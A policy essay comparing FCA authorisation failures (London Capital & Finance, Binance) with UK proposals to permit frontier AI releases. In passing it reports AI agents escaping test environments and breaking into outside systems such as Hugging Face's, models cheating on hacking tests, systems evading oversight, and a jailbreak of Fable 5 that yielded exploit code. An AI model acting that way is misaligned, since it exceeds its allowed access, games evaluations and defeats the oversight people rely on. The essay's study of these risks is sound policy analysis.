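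Authorisation gave LCF more control over its advertising. It had previously relied on an authorised firm, Sentient Capital, to approve its promotions under section 21. Once authorised, LCF could issue its own, and by April 2017 it was telling the FCA that it no longer needed Sentient. Sentient's check had not been very independent anyway, because the two firms had the same compliance officer. The FCA staff who exchanged letters with Sentient in 2016 did not notice this.

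### Warnings that never came together

Less than six weeks after the FCA authorised LCF, a member of the public rang the FCA's helpline to say that the company might be a "pyramid scam". The caller had read its accounts and wanted to know why it had only £8 in the bank, and why it had lent just £140,000 the year before when it now claimed to have lent millions. Helpline staff passed on a concern about LCF's website and permissions, but left out the suspicion of fraud.

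The same person rang the helpline at least 15 times up to February 2018. Its instructions did not make clear whether staff should report suspected fraud in an authorised firm's unregulated business, so they often didn't report it.

Another team at the FCA was checking LCF's advertisements. It raised problems with them six times between January 2016 and August 2017. One was a claim of "Protection 100%" on bonds that could lose all their value. Each time, LCF changed the wording and the team closed the file. In April 2017 the team found that the old version of the website was back. LCF blamed its technical providers, and the FCA accepted this. A member of the team doubted that the case was worth mentioning in the weekly report.

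In January 2017 the FCA received a copy of an anonymous letter to the police. The writer alleged that LCF had raised £30 million and lent it to companies controlled by "the main players". The FCA was reviewing LCF's application for a wider permission at the time, and a supervisor asked the staff handling it to wait. The FCA then spoke to a detective and dropped the matter, because it believed the letter was about a different company with a similar name. The FCA could not show Gloster any record of what the detective had said.

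On 12 June 2017 the FCA's advertising team wrote to LCF about a misleading advertisement in the *Daily Telegraph*, and the next day the FCA approved the wider permission. The person who reviewed that application had no accountancy qualification and told Gloster's team that allegations of fraud were "principally a matter for the police".

Gloster traced these failures to three causes. Staff paid too little attention to anything outside the FCA's formal remit, treated each breach as an isolated event, and had not learned to spot signs of fraud in a company's accounts. A section 166 review of LCF's loans might have made up for the third, since an accountant could have checked who the borrowers were. But apart from writing to LCF about its advertisements, the FCA took no action over LCF's repeated breaches until late 2018.

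The FCA answered that it had limited resources and that Gloster was judging it with hindsight. She accepted that it had to set priorities, but thought LCF was an extreme case because the FCA had received so many warnings. She did not try to estimate how much less investors would have lost if the FCA had acted sooner. The FCA had also known for some time that its supervision of smaller firms needed work. The FCA says it commissioned the consultancy PA Consulting in 2016 to assess this. The improvements that followed were still not working properly when LCF collapsed.

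A regulator of frontier models would have far fewer permissions to watch than the FCA does, so their number would be less of an excuse for poor supervision. It could still make the FCA's other mistakes. One team might test a model before release, another handle misuse reports and a third read complaints from the public, without anyone comparing their findings.

### How authorisation reassured investors

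Many bondholders told Gloster that they would not have invested if the FCA had not regulated LCF. They had lost money and were hoping for compensation, so their accounts may overstate how much the FCA's name mattered. The bondholders also had other reasons to trust the company. From November 2017 LCF offered its bonds within tax-free Individual Savings Accounts, and its sales rose sharply. The bonds did not qualify for these accounts, but neither the FCA nor the tax authority checked.

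LCF's behaviour is better evidence, because the company plainly thought its FCA authorisation would sell bonds. In September 2016 the FCA objected that "Authorised and regulated by the Financial Conduct Authority" was the first selling point on LCF's website, in bold type. LCF toned this down, but the FCA complained about similar wording three more times.

Some FCA helpline staff told callers that the bonds were reputable because LCF was authorised, and a few wrongly said that the UK's financial compensation scheme covered the bonds. Investors who checked the FCA's public register would have found LCF listed, with no warning that an authorised firm might also sell unregulated products.

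The Treasury Committee's *The Financial Conduct Authority's Regulation of London Capital & Finance plc* says this "halo effect" is probably inevitable as long as authorised firms can also carry on unregulated business. WiredGov reports that the committee wanted the FCA to make such firms spell out the risks of that business to customers.

A clearer label might not have been enough. The FCA had already told firms in its guidance that if they named it as their regulator, they should make clear which of their activities it did not regulate, and LCF repeatedly failed to do so. An AI developer with permission for one model could likewise advertise that permission while selling another model that no regulator had examined, so the regulator would have to check what the developer told its customers as well as what its models did.

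### The intervention and the reforms

The FCA discovered the problem largely by chance. In the late summer of 2018, LCF submitted a prospectus for a further £250 million of bonds to the FCA's prospectus review team. The team, which included a qualified accountant, noticed that LCF's loans had grown from £10 million to £50 million in a year and would soon reach £130 million, yet the company had never recorded a bad debt. It told the supervisors, who opened a case and did nothing more. In October an intelligence officer looking into a different firm found damaging information about LCF in an outside database.

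Supervisors had that information by 18 October, and the FCA arrived at LCF's offices unannounced on 10 December. LCF had recently told the FCA that its bonds were bringing in £10 million to £15 million a month. At that rate, investors would have paid in between £17 million and £26 million while the FCA prepared its visit. Gloster accepted that the visit took planning and that there were concerns about firearms, but did not think this fully excused the delay.

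During the visit, the FCA ordered LCF to withdraw its advertising for the bonds, using for the first time a 2012 power to ban misleading promotions. Three days later, LCF applied for a requirement that barred it from issuing or approving any financial promotion. Neither step required a new law. The FCA's *Final Notice* (2024) on LCF's former compliance director records that the FCA punished LCF itself much later, in October 2023, for misleading advertising throughout its time as an authorised firm.

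Gloster made 13 recommendations, nine of them to the FCA. They include training staff to read accounts, looking at a firm's business as a whole, passing on fraud allegations about unregulated business, and keeping all the information about a firm in one system that alerts supervisors automatically. The FCA apologised for its errors and accepted all nine. It also made permanent its ban on marketing speculative mini-bonds to ordinary investors. The ban probably protects more directly against another LCF, because it does not depend on a supervisor spotting the fraud.

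The other four recommendations were for the Treasury. One was to reconsider the scope of the FCA's remit, and another was to settle whether the FCA or the tax authority should check products like LCF's savings accounts. The government later used public money to compensate many of the bondholders.

The Treasury had begun work on the approver permission before Gloster reported. That reform would have covered Sentient's approval of LCF's early promotions, but not the advertising that LCF issued itself after June 2016.

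### Binance's British company

Binance, the world's largest crypto exchange, acquired its UK authorisation by buying EddieUK, a company the FCA had authorised in April 2018. The FCA received Binance's notice of the purchase on 27 April 2020 and approved the deal on 29 May. EddieUK kept its permissions and became Binance Markets Limited.

The FCA soon worried that customers would misunderstand what those permissions covered. By the end of June 2020, Binance Markets had accepted a voluntary requirement to stop presenting itself as an FCA-regulated platform for buying cryptocurrencies, and had promised not to offer crypto services until it could do so legally. The FCA dealt with the halo effect within about a month of the takeover, far faster than with LCF.

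But British customers could already use Binance's main website, binance.com, which other companies in the group ran from abroad. While considering an application from Binance Markets to register as a crypto business, the FCA found that the site appeared to offer crypto derivatives, which are contracts whose value depends on the price of a cryptocurrency. It had banned their sale to ordinary British consumers in October 2020, but nothing on the site appeared to stop a British customer from buying them.

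In April and May 2021 the FCA sent Binance Markets two formal demands for information, asking how the group was organised, how British customers could buy its products, and which company was behind binance.com. Binance Markets replied that some of these questions were not "appropriate, or in any way relevant" to its application, and never identified the company.

On 25 June 2021 the FCA used its own-initiative power to impose requirements on Binance Markets, with immediate effect. The company could not carry on any regulated activity without the FCA's written consent, and had five days to take down its advertising and put a notice on binance.com. The FCA's *First Supervisory Notice* (2021) relies on all three grounds in section 55L: Binance Markets had done no regulated business for over a year, the FCA wanted to protect consumers, and the company was failing a threshold condition because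 it was "not capable of being effectively supervised".

The notice shows how little the order could achieve. The FCA had set its wording, which told visitors that the requirements did "not change any arrangements" for people using binance.com. Binance also said publicly that Binance Markets offered nothing through the website and had not yet launched its British business (Fortune, 2021).

The FCA confirmed in August 2021 that Binance Markets had done everything the order required. The FCA's *Consumer warning on Binance Markets Limited and the Binance Group* (2021) nevertheless stated that the wider group still appeared to be serving British customers online. Binance Markets gave up its permissions in May 2023, having never used them under Binance's ownership.

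The publicity may have had more effect on Binance than the FCA's order. After the FCA's warning, Barclays, NatWest, HSBC and other large banks blocked their customers' payments to the exchange, according to Forkast (2021). This made Binance harder to use from Britain, but the banks made that decision themselves and could reverse it.

The FCA might have learned more by asking its questions before it approved the takeover. In May 2020 Binance still needed the FCA's consent to the deal, so it would have had more reason to answer. The FCA could then have objected to a group it could not supervise, or approved the deal and imposed a requirement on the company afterwards. It did not explain in the notice what it had known about the group in May 2020. An AI regulator would have similar leverage just before a release, when the developer still needed its approval.

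### The firm that approved Binance's advertising

The South China Morning Post reports that from 8 October 2023, the ban in section 21 also covered promotions of cryptoassets, wherever the company behind them was based. Binance was neither authorised nor registered in the UK, so it needed an authorised firm to approve its promotions. It chose Rebuildingsociety.com, a small British platform for lending between individuals and businesses, and told the FCA about the arrangement on 2 October.

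On 10 October, two days after the new rules began, the FCA imposed requirements on Rebuildingsociety.com under section 55L. The firm could no longer approve crypto promotions for unauthorised businesses, and had until 5pm the next day to withdraw the approvals it had already given (FX News Group's *FCA restricts rebuildingsociety.com from approving crypto promotions* (2023)). It protested that it had gone "above and beyond" its duties. The FCA also refused its request for more time to comply with the new rules, and the firm said it would appeal against both decisions, according to the Cyprus Mail's *UK financial regulator blocks company from approving Binance marketing* (2023).

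Binance stopped accepting new British customers at 5pm on 16 October, less than a week after the FCA's order. It said the pause was temporary while it looked for another approver. FX News Group's *Binance ceases accepting UK clients due to new crypto advertising regime* (2023) reports that existing customers kept the services they already had. The FCA (2023) explained that customers of a crypto firm that had lost its approver could still receive the messages they needed to withdraw or sell their holdings, but not promotions for further investment.

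The FCA used section 55L against British companies in both 2021 and 2023. The company in the 2021 case was irrelevant to Binance's trade with British customers. By 2023, however, Binance needed Rebuildingsociety.com or another approver to advertise lawfully to those customers, because Parliament had applied the advertising ban to any advertising aimed at a British audience, wherever the advertiser was based.

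An AI law could repeat the weakness of the 2021 order by placing conditions on a developer's London office while an American parent company ran the model and held the contracts with users. Conditions on serving people in the UK would be harder to avoid, although a developer might leave the British market instead.

The 2023 rules also depended on Binance's willingness to obey them. Many smaller exchanges were less cooperative, and the FCA added 146 crypto firms to its public Warning List on the first day, according to Linklaters' *FCA shows it means business as it starts to enforce crypto* (2023). The FCA uses the list to warn consumers to stay away from those firms, but listing them does not block their websites.

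## What has been proposed for frontier AI in the UK

The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026) explains that regulators lack the power to test AI systems before release, and cannot prevent a release even if they think the risks are unacceptable. As of 2026, no British regulator could give the developer of a frontier model an order like the one the FCA gave Rebuildingsociety.com in October 2023, to withdraw its approvals of crypto advertising within about a day.

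By early December 2026, MPs, peers, researchers and campaigners had suggested ways to fill this gap, and ministers had tabled a narrower measure. Most of the suggestions are outlines. They often name a power without saying when a regulator would use it or what would happen to a developer that disobeyed.

### The lapsed plan for compulsory testing

In the King's Speech of July 2024, Keir Starmer's government promised to seek legislation placing "requirements on those working to develop the most powerful artificial intelligence models". Ministers planned to turn the developers' voluntary testing agreements into legal duties. *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers* (Rijo, 2026) reports that no such Bill had appeared more than two years after the speech.

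A legal duty to submit models for testing would have solved part of the problem. American developers would have had to choose between British law and the White House's September 2026 request to keep new models from AISI. But AISI could still only have reported what it found. Testing would not have put a hold on a model's release or made release subject to permission unless somebody had the power to act on the results.

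By spring 2026 the government was stressing a different approach. On 28 April, Kanishka Narayan, then a junior technology minister, answered a parliamentary question about requiring independent safety assessments before anyone developed AI with dangerous offensive capabilities. He said that nearly all AI should be regulated "at the point of use", according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). This means each industry's regulator deals with AI in that industry, so a health regulator would look at a hospital's diagnostic software and the FCA at a bank's lending model.

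This works reasonably well for software with one purpose, but a frontier model has thousands. A health regulator that finds a fault in such a model can stop a hospital from using it but cannot make the developer fix it. The Joint Committee on Human Rights similarly complains that existing law mostly places responsibility on users of AI and leaves out its designers. Large developers can also shift legal liability to their customers, who are often less able to spot risks or prevent harm.

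Andy Burnham replaced Starmer in the summer of 2026. He promoted Narayan to Minister of State for Artificial Intelligence on 20 July, with a right to attend Cabinet, but the promised Bill did not return.

### Prior approval for high-risk systems

The Joint Committee on Human Rights, made up of MPs and peers, published its full report, *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI*, in September 2026 after an inquiry of more than a year. The report recommends a dedicated AI Bill and a new regulator. Much of its evidence was about harms that people were already suffering, such as sexualised deepfake images and software that flagged workers for disciplinary action without good reason.

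The Bill would sort AI systems by risk. Software for shopping or planning a party would face light requirements. A system with a high risk of harming human rights would need approval before anyone could provide or deploy it. This is the same general kind of gateway as section 19 of FSMA. The new regulator would presumably approve these systems, since the committee wants a single independent body to write codes of practice, monitor AI harms and punish wrongdoing. Rijo adds that the regulator could withdraw systems from the market.

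Everyone in the supply chain would also have to carry out due diligence, meaning reasonable checks to prevent unacceptable harm. The checks would be stricter for companies with more control over the system and for more serious risks. Approval alone would not fulfil a developer's duty, much as an authorised firm still has to follow the FCA's rules.

It is less clear whether the regulator could attach conditions to an approval. The committee drafted no clauses, and its summary of the recommendation on prior approval does not mention conditions. If the regulator could only approve or refuse, it would have the same difficulty as a regulator with a hold. It could reduce this difficulty through its codes of practice, but those would apply to all developers in a category, whereas the FCA can impose a requirement on a single firm.

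The test also fits some systems better than others. Before approving a face recognition system for the police, a regulator could check whether it made more mistakes with some ethnic groups. A general model that is unusually good at finding flaws in software has no single use to check. Its worst effects might be on hospital computers and, through them, on patients. Lawyers could argue at length about whether that made the model a high risk to human rights. The committee wants the law to cover models as well as the products built on them, so Parliament could settle the argument in the Bill.

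The committee wants to ban the most dangerous technology. The ban would cover subliminal manipulation and some uses of biometric data, with a public consultation on the exact list. It would also cover the development of "very powerful AI systems", including artificial superintelligence, if they risked very serious and widespread harm, for instance by escaping human control. This is stricter than a hold because no one would later lift the ban.

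Someone would still have to decide whether a particular model fell under the ban. Because the ban applies to development, the regulator would need to examine models during training, long before a developer asked for approval to release one.

### Conditions for public release

The Ada Lovelace Institute, an independent data and AI research group, came closer to the financial regimes in July 2026. It proposed a dedicated regulator that could compel developers to give access to their models for testing, set conditions for public release, and intervene when somebody identified a harm. According to MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026), the institute reasoned that AISI had built world-class technical skills but had no connection to any regulator that could act on its findings.

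Each of the three powers has a rough equivalent at the FCA, which can demand information from an applicant, limit what a new firm may do, and impose requirements later if the firm causes concern. Together, the three proposed powers would let a regulator monitor a model through testing, release and any misuse, and change the terms of its release along the way.

The phrase "set conditions for public release" can mean two things. The regulator might write general rules for every public release, such as a minimum standard for safeguards against biological misuse, and a developer that met them could release its model without seeking approval. Or the regulator might have to consent to each release and attach conditions to that consent. Only the second is a permission with conditions. The first is closer to the FCA's ordinary advertising rules. Firms must follow those rules but do not have to submit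 each advertisement.

The wording also refers to public release, so it might not cover a model such as Anthropic's Mythos, which only vetted organisations can use. A regulator might want to set terms for such a restricted release too.

AISI's present role could make ministers cautious about any of these proposals. *The UK's AI Security Institute* (Taylor, 2026) describes the institute as being in a delicate position as calls for regulation grow. The institute keeps Britain informed about powerful AI agents, and it depends on the goodwill of the companies that a new law would regulate.

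### Legal duties without prior consent

A law could also leave developers free to release their models but punish careless releases. In *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level*, Ritchie wants a single regulator to enforce companies' existing promises to identify and manage risks, test their models before deployment and tell governments how they did so.

Ritchie argues that having one body make sure the underlying model is sound could reduce the total amount of regulation, because the regulators of health, finance and education would have less to check separately. The approach would also address gaps in the present system and give Britain more influence abroad.

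Developers would probably find this proposal the easiest to accept, because it would require them to do what they have said they will do. Its strength would therefore depend on the wording of their promises. A company that had promised to test for cyberattack skills but not for persuasion could release a very persuasive model without breaking the rule. The law would also encourage developers to make vaguer promises, unless Parliament fixed the minimum content.

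In 2025, the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, proposed a principles-based regulator. Under this approach, the law sets broad aims, such as keeping the risk of serious harm low, and the regulator judges whether a developer's methods achieve them. The Joint Committee on Human Rights favours a similar approach, with general principles in an Act and the details in codes of practice that the government can update more quickly.

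Principles suit a technology that changes several times a year. A statute that named a particular safety test in 2024 would probably have been out of date by 2026. But the choice between principles and detailed rules does not settle whether a developer needs permission first. FSMA combines a strict authorisation gateway with threshold conditions that are mostly broad principles, and Parliament could equally set principles for developers without requiring them to get anyone's consent.

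### "Guardrails for growth"

The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published its report on 18 November 2026, after a series of incidents in which AI agents broke out of test environments, got into government systems and bypassed safeguards. The report lists ten gaps in British AI safety policy and makes recommendations on each. Three directly concern release: developers do not have to produce evidence of safety before release, nobody has the power "to restrict or halt deployment", and there are too few safeguards for releases that cannot be undone.

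The committee treats these as separate problems, but much would depend on how Parliament combined them. Parliament could require a developer to file its safety evidence but let it release the model the next day, leaving the regulator to read the evidence afterwards and restrict the model if necessary. This might be adequate for a hosted model, because the developer could still switch it off. But if the model's weights were open, thousands of people would already have downloaded it by the time the regulator read the evidence.

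The same three reforms would amount to a permission with conditions if the regulator had to accept the evidence before release. The word "restrict" suggests that the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee wants an option between blocking a release and allowing it freely, which a hold does not provide. The Committee also discusses irreversible release separately, which suggests stricter rules for open weights. But the summary does not say that every frontier release should need consent, so the report leaves the choice open.

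The committee wants the government to decide how much risk is acceptable and answer to Parliament for that decision, with advice from researchers and industry. In financial law, by contrast, Parliament wrote the threshold conditions, and the FCA decides without asking a minister whether each firm meets them. An AI law could follow a similar pattern, with ministers setting the acceptable level of risk and a regulator deciding whether each model stays within it. That would make it harder for a developer to win approval by lobbying.

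Ministers would struggle to set that level. Rough notes that people still disagree about what the risks of AI are, how likely they are and how best to reduce them. The FCA can refuse an adviser with too little capital because people broadly agree on what capital is for, but two competent testers might disagree about whether the same AI model would help a terrorist.

The committee also lists gaps that a release permission would not cover. One is the lack of controls on training and on companies' internal use of models before release. An agent that escapes from a test environment may do damage before the developer has decided whether to sell it. The committee also wants mandatory incident reports, independent checks of safety claims, better routes to compensation and protection for whistleblowers. All of these would give a regulator better information than the FCA had about London Capital &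 Finance.

The committee doubts that any single approach will be enough and suggests that Britain may need five together: targeted laws for known risks, a legal duty on developers to prevent harm, digital rights, criminal penalties for people who misuse models, and an international convention. It has asked for evidence on how Britain could use its G20 presidency in 2027 to secure the convention.

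### Bans and a kill switch

Alex Sobel, the Labour MP who chairs the human rights committee, presented the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill to the Commons on 8 September 2026. It would prohibit the development of AI far more capable than people. The law firm Pinsent Masons quotes him as warning that such a system would be "a rogue power stationed inside our data centres".

The *UK ASI Security Bill*, proposed by the campaign group ControlAI, would ban artificial superintelligence (ASI) and create powers to monitor and control AI development. It defines several dangerous capabilities, including the ability to design or obtain chemical, biological or nuclear weapons independently. ControlAI says it is working with legislators in other countries on similar bans.

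Another definition covers the ability to manipulate or deceive people into doing things that would foreseeably cause serious harm. The harm can be psychological, and the draft mentions psychotic conditions and sustained social isolation. A court might have to decide whether this definition includes an ordinary chatbot that persuades a lonely user to stop seeing friends. This shows how hard it is to define a forbidden capability in a way that covers future systems but not existing ones.

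*UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026) reports that the government would not support the Bill, which was therefore unlikely to become law. ControlAI has also proposed tiered licences, with stricter terms for more capable systems. These licences are closer to conditional permission, because a developer below the level of the ban could continue if it accepted the terms for its tier.

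MPs had earlier proposed a "kill switch" amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, a government measure to protect essential services from cyberattacks. Andrea Miotti, who runs ControlAI, argued that Britain was not truly sovereign over AI if it could not "pull the plug" on a threat to national security on its own soil, according to Computer Weekly. A power like this is a hold that the government would use after something had gone wrong. It would work on computers in Britain, but many frontier models run elsewhere.

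| Proposal | Who decides | What triggers a decision | Conditions possible? | Sanction or remedy | Kind of power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint Committee on Human Rights: prior approval | Presumably the new regulator | High risk of harm to human rights | Not stated | Penalties from the regulator, removal from the market | Permission, with conditions left open |
| Joint Committee on Human Rights: prohibitions | Parliament, after a consultation | Listed uses, and very powerful systems that risk very serious harm | No | Penalties from the regulator | Ban |
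| Ada Lovelace Institute | A dedicated regulator | Public release, or discovery of a harm | Yes | Intervention by the regulator | Closest to a permission with conditions |
| Ritchie | A single regulator of models | A broken safety commitment | Only those in the commitments | Enforcement, in a form not stated | Legal duty without prior consent |
| Centre for the Governance of AI | A principles-based regulator | Depends on the principles | Left open | Left open | Left open |
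| Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee | Government sets acceptable risk | Risk thresholds that the government has yet to define | Probably, since it wants a power to restrict | Restricting or halting deployment | Left open |
| ControlAI: superintelligence Bill | Parliament | Superintelligence, with defined dangerous capabilities | No | State powers of monitoring and control | Ban |
| ControlAI: tiered licences | A licensing body | The capability of the system | Yes, by tier | Presumably loss of the licence | Permission with conditions |
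| "Kill switch" amendment | Government | A threat to national security | No | Shutdown | Hold |

### Whether anyone has cited the FCA

None of these groups names the FCA as its model in the published summaries of its proposal. The Joint Committee on Human Rights suggests the European Union's AI Act as a starting point for the due diligence duties it proposes. When the committee questioned regulators in February 2026 about their lack of power to approve or refuse AI products, a member drew a comparison with medicines, according to Computer Weekly's *Lack of resources greatest hurdle for regulating AI, MPs told*. The comparison with FCA authorisation and change-in-control approval therefore comes from outside the debate.

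The developer of a hosted model can change it every week, so the regulator has to supervise a continuing business, as the FCA does. Medicines are in one way the more natural comparison, since their regulator licenses a product and the FCA mostly licenses firms, but a tablet stays the same after approval.

Evidence at the February hearing also suggested that a new statute would not be enough. At least 13 British regulators have some responsibility for AI, and those that gave evidence said they needed more money and closer cooperation as well as legal powers.

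### The AI clause in the cyber Bill

Howse (2026) reported on 4 September, in *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill*, that ministers were exploring powers to restrict access to AI systems that posed serious risks to national security. Such powers could have led to something like conditional permission, since a restriction on access need not be a complete ban.

The government had not settled on a plan. In a letter of 23 September, Narayan (2026) told the business committee that "the full range of potential interventions" was under consideration. He also denied having written to Cabinet colleagues about AI regulation the week before, and enclosed a newspaper article he had written as a statement of the government's approach. Two weeks later, Breese (2026) reported in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* that ministers were struggling to agree on how far the rules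 should go and which risks they should address.

On 12 October the government announced the measures described in the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026). It said it would consider using the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill to protect hospitals and utilities from AI, including systems that evade human oversight. It would also look at how companies could report serious AI incidents and near misses, and would plan its response to a major incident caused by AI agents. Two pilot projects had already used frontier models to find and fix over 1,000 possible weaknesses in government computer systems.

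None of this gave anyone power over a release. Narayan told developers "if you cannot adequately control the risks, do not release the system", which relies on each company to hold back its own release. Near-miss reports would still be useful to a future regulator.

The government tabled an AI clause for the Bill later that month. The most detailed public account comes from a critic, Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*. According to Smith, the government would have very broad discretion to inspect AI companies, test their systems and make them run their own tests. Politicians could then sanction companies that did not comply.

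A model and its developer could both come under the Bill as critical suppliers once an essential service, such as an energy company or a data centre, relied on the model, wherever the developer was based. The developer would not need anyone's permission to release the model, and might come under the Bill only months afterwards. On this account, the clause resembles the FCA's power to demand information from a firm that is already trading and order a section 166 review of it, rather than a hold or a permission with conditions.

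Under the clause, a Chinese developer of an open-weight model might become a critical supplier because a British energy company had downloaded the model, without the developer knowing or earning anything from it. British ministers would struggle to make the developer run tests. They would have far more influence over the energy company, just as the FCA had more influence over Rebuildingsociety.com than over Binance.

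Smith mainly objects that the clause has lacked scrutiny and could reduce Britain's access to models. The government introduced it at the last substantive stage for amendments, and Smith expected Monday 26 October to be the only real chance to debate it. Britain has no developer of general-purpose frontier models and depends on American and Chinese ones. Smith cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI that found developers delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in the UK and 11% in the EU, compared with the United States.

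Those delays happened before Britain had any law on frontier releases, so a licensing system cannot have caused them. The higher EU figure fits Smith's view that regulation keeps some models away, though the two markets also differ in other ways. A delay may be useful if the model is dangerous, and the percentages do not show which delays were useful.

The Bill was still before Parliament on 30 November, when the government said it would table a further amendment committing itself to review whether the new rules should cover government services. The Prime Minister's Office said that day that the Bill would toughen security rules for essential services, extend them to data centres and IT providers, and require serious attacks to be reported within 24 hours. It also mentioned tougher fines, but no powers over AI developers.

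### The Prime Minister's four guardrails

On the same day, Burnham told a committee of senior MPs that it was time for "a new conversation about AI". He had just received a letter in which AISI warned that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them, though the institute stressed that it was highly uncertain about this. According to the transcript published by Byrne (2026) in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*, Burnham added that public bodies and companies had reported more AI-assisted cyberattacks in November than in the previous six months combined.

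Burnham proposed four international guardrails. People should be able to control AI and step in when it goes wrong. Developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts, perhaps working inside the companies, should check how developers manage those risks. Finally, AI should serve good purposes, and developers should keep powerful models out of the hands of bad actors.

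The last of these would affect releases most. A developer following it might offer its strongest models only to vetted organisations, as Anthropic does with Mythos, and might decide against publishing weights. A regulator could make both measures binding as conditions of a permission. Burnham's guardrails are principles for governments to negotiate and give no regulator the power to refuse a release or set terms for it.

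Under the government's plan, AISI would publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami, and Britain would then use its own G20 presidency to seek an agreement called the Manchester Compact. Burnham would chair a new Cabinet committee on AI. The Budget had also provided another £500 million to test frontier AI, build AI-powered cyber defences, and protect schools, hospitals and councils.

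Liam Byrne, the chair of the business committee, welcomed the principles but asked whether the companies would follow them. He said Anthropic had recently redacted much of an outside evaluator's evidence about how the company used AI to keep AI safe. Burnham replied that he had been talking directly to the leading companies, and that some people in the industry had told the government that intervention was needed.

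## A permission for frontier models built from the financial cases

None of the British proposals explains step by step how a regulator would permit the release of a frontier model. The financial gateways can supply many of the missing steps, although Parliament wrote each for a different purpose.

| | New firm | New owner of a firm | Approver of promotions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Carrying on a regulated activity in the UK | Deciding to acquire or increase control, usually from 10% of shares or votes | Approving promotions for unauthorised businesses |
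| Legal test | The firm will meet the threshold conditions and keep meeting them | The regulator can object only to incomplete information or on six listed grounds | The FCA can refuse if it considers this desirable to advance its operational objectives |
| Clock | 6 months if complete, 12 if not | 60 working days, with one pause | 6 months if complete, 12 if not |
| Effect of silence | No permission | Automatic approval | No permission |
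| Conditions | Fewer activities, limits on customers, requirements such as a deposit cap | Almost any that advance the regulator's objectives | Limits on the types of investment |
| Later changes | The regulator can narrow the permission or impose requirements | The regulator can change the conditions, or object to the owner and freeze its votes | The FCA can narrow or cancel the permission |
| Main sanction | Up to two years in prison for trading without permission | A fine for buying without approval, up to two years in prison for defying an objection | A fine or public censure for the approver, prosecution for the advertiser |

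An AI law could borrow from all three. A developer would get a standing permission, as a new firm does. It would then notify the regulator of each new model or material change, much as a buyer gives notice of a takeover. Private assessors licensed by the regulator would test every release, including small updates that the regulator had no time to examine. No British government or committee has proposed this combination, and some parts of the analogy are much weaker than others.

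### The developer's permission

A developer would need this permission before offering any frontier model to people in the UK. The regulator would examine the company once, ideally while its next model was still in training. New financial firms typically wait four or five months for authorisation, which would be bearable for a one-off check. Developers that already had UK users could continue under temporary permissions, as buy-now-pay-later lenders did.

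Several of the threshold conditions would suit frontier models. To meet the condition on effective supervision, the applicant would have to be the company that runs the model and holds the contracts with users, not a local subsidiary like Binance Markets. Appropriate resources would include enough people to maintain the safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the company doubled the number of staff working on safeguards in the month before it launched Fable 5, by moving people from other teams. A regulator might ask how many of them would still be doing that work three months later.

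A release permission comes too late to prevent any harm a model does during training, but the developer's permission could help. The FCA can impose requirements that cover a firm's unregulated activities, so an AI regulator with the same power could set security rules for training even if training needed no approval.

OpenAI imposed rules of this kind on itself in the summer of 2026, after its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to its *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI paused some training for two weeks, isolated its training computers more strictly, and did not restart one large training run until 28 August.

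The FCA's rules on money have no good counterpart for frontier models. A deposit cap limits what a new bank's customers can lose, and even the promise the FCA wanted from Dye & Durham was capped. Nobody can calculate a maximum loss for a model that helps someone attack a power grid, and most of the victims would not be the developer's customers.

### Notice of a new model

For each new model, the developer would send the regulator its test results, a description of the safeguards, and a plan for who would get access. The rest of the procedure could follow the rules on takeovers. The regulator would confirm that the notice was complete, could pause its review once to ask for more information, and could impose interim conditions while the two sides disputed the final ones. An approval would lapse if the developer did not use it in time. Takeover approvals usually last a year, but three months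 might be enough for a model, because the regulator's comparison with rival models would soon be out of date.

Automatic approval should not carry over to frontier models, because a missed deadline could allow the release of a dangerous model. The rule planned for provisional licences would be safer. A model already permitted for vetted users would stay restricted to them until the regulator decided whether to allow public release.

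The closed list of grounds for refusing a buyer depends on broad agreement about what makes a bad owner.

### The missing test of acceptable risk

There is no such agreement about AI models, as the US government and Anthropic found in June 2026. On 12 June, three days after the release of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the government barred Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to either model. Researchers at Amazon had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. Their prompts led the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit the flaw.

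Anthropic repeated the tests on other models. Several weaker ones found the same flaws, and every model it tried could write the demonstration, so it concluded that the bypass gave attackers nothing new. The government, however, was worried that people could get around the safeguards at all. Wingrove and Metz (2026), in *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*, quote the company's complaint that applying the same standard to everyone would "essentially halt all new model deployments". They add that it was unclear what Anthropic had to do to satisfy the government.

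Anthropic had an obvious interest in a lenient standard, but it was right to say that no agreed standard existed. It has since begun drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The draft would score a bypass, or "jailbreak", on how much it adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little effort an attacker needs, and how easily people could find the technique. This would help a regulator decide how urgently to respond to a bypass, but it would not settle whether the model was safe enough to release.

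The American government is working on its own test, but outsiders may never see it. Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* explains that an order of 2 June told agencies to develop a classified benchmark of hacking ability and use it to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". In August, Forlini (2026) reported that the White House did not plan to publish its framework for vetting models either. Secrecy makes it harder for developers to train a model to pass the test, but it would also make it hard for a British developer that lost its case to appeal, because the developer could not read the standard.

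Hacking ability is also hard to measure. The AI Security Institute has found models cheating in all of its hacking tests, and has shown that they can solve harder tasks when testers let them use more computing power. A legal limit on hacking ability would mean very little unless it also fixed how much computing power models could use in the tests.

A regulator could instead compare each model with those already on the market, and ask what more it would let a criminal do. This is practical, and it would probably have allowed Fable 5 to stay available in June. But the standard would weaken with every release, because each new model would become part of the comparison for the next. If ten developers each released a model slightly more dangerous than the last, the regulator would approve all ten, even if the total increase in risk was large.

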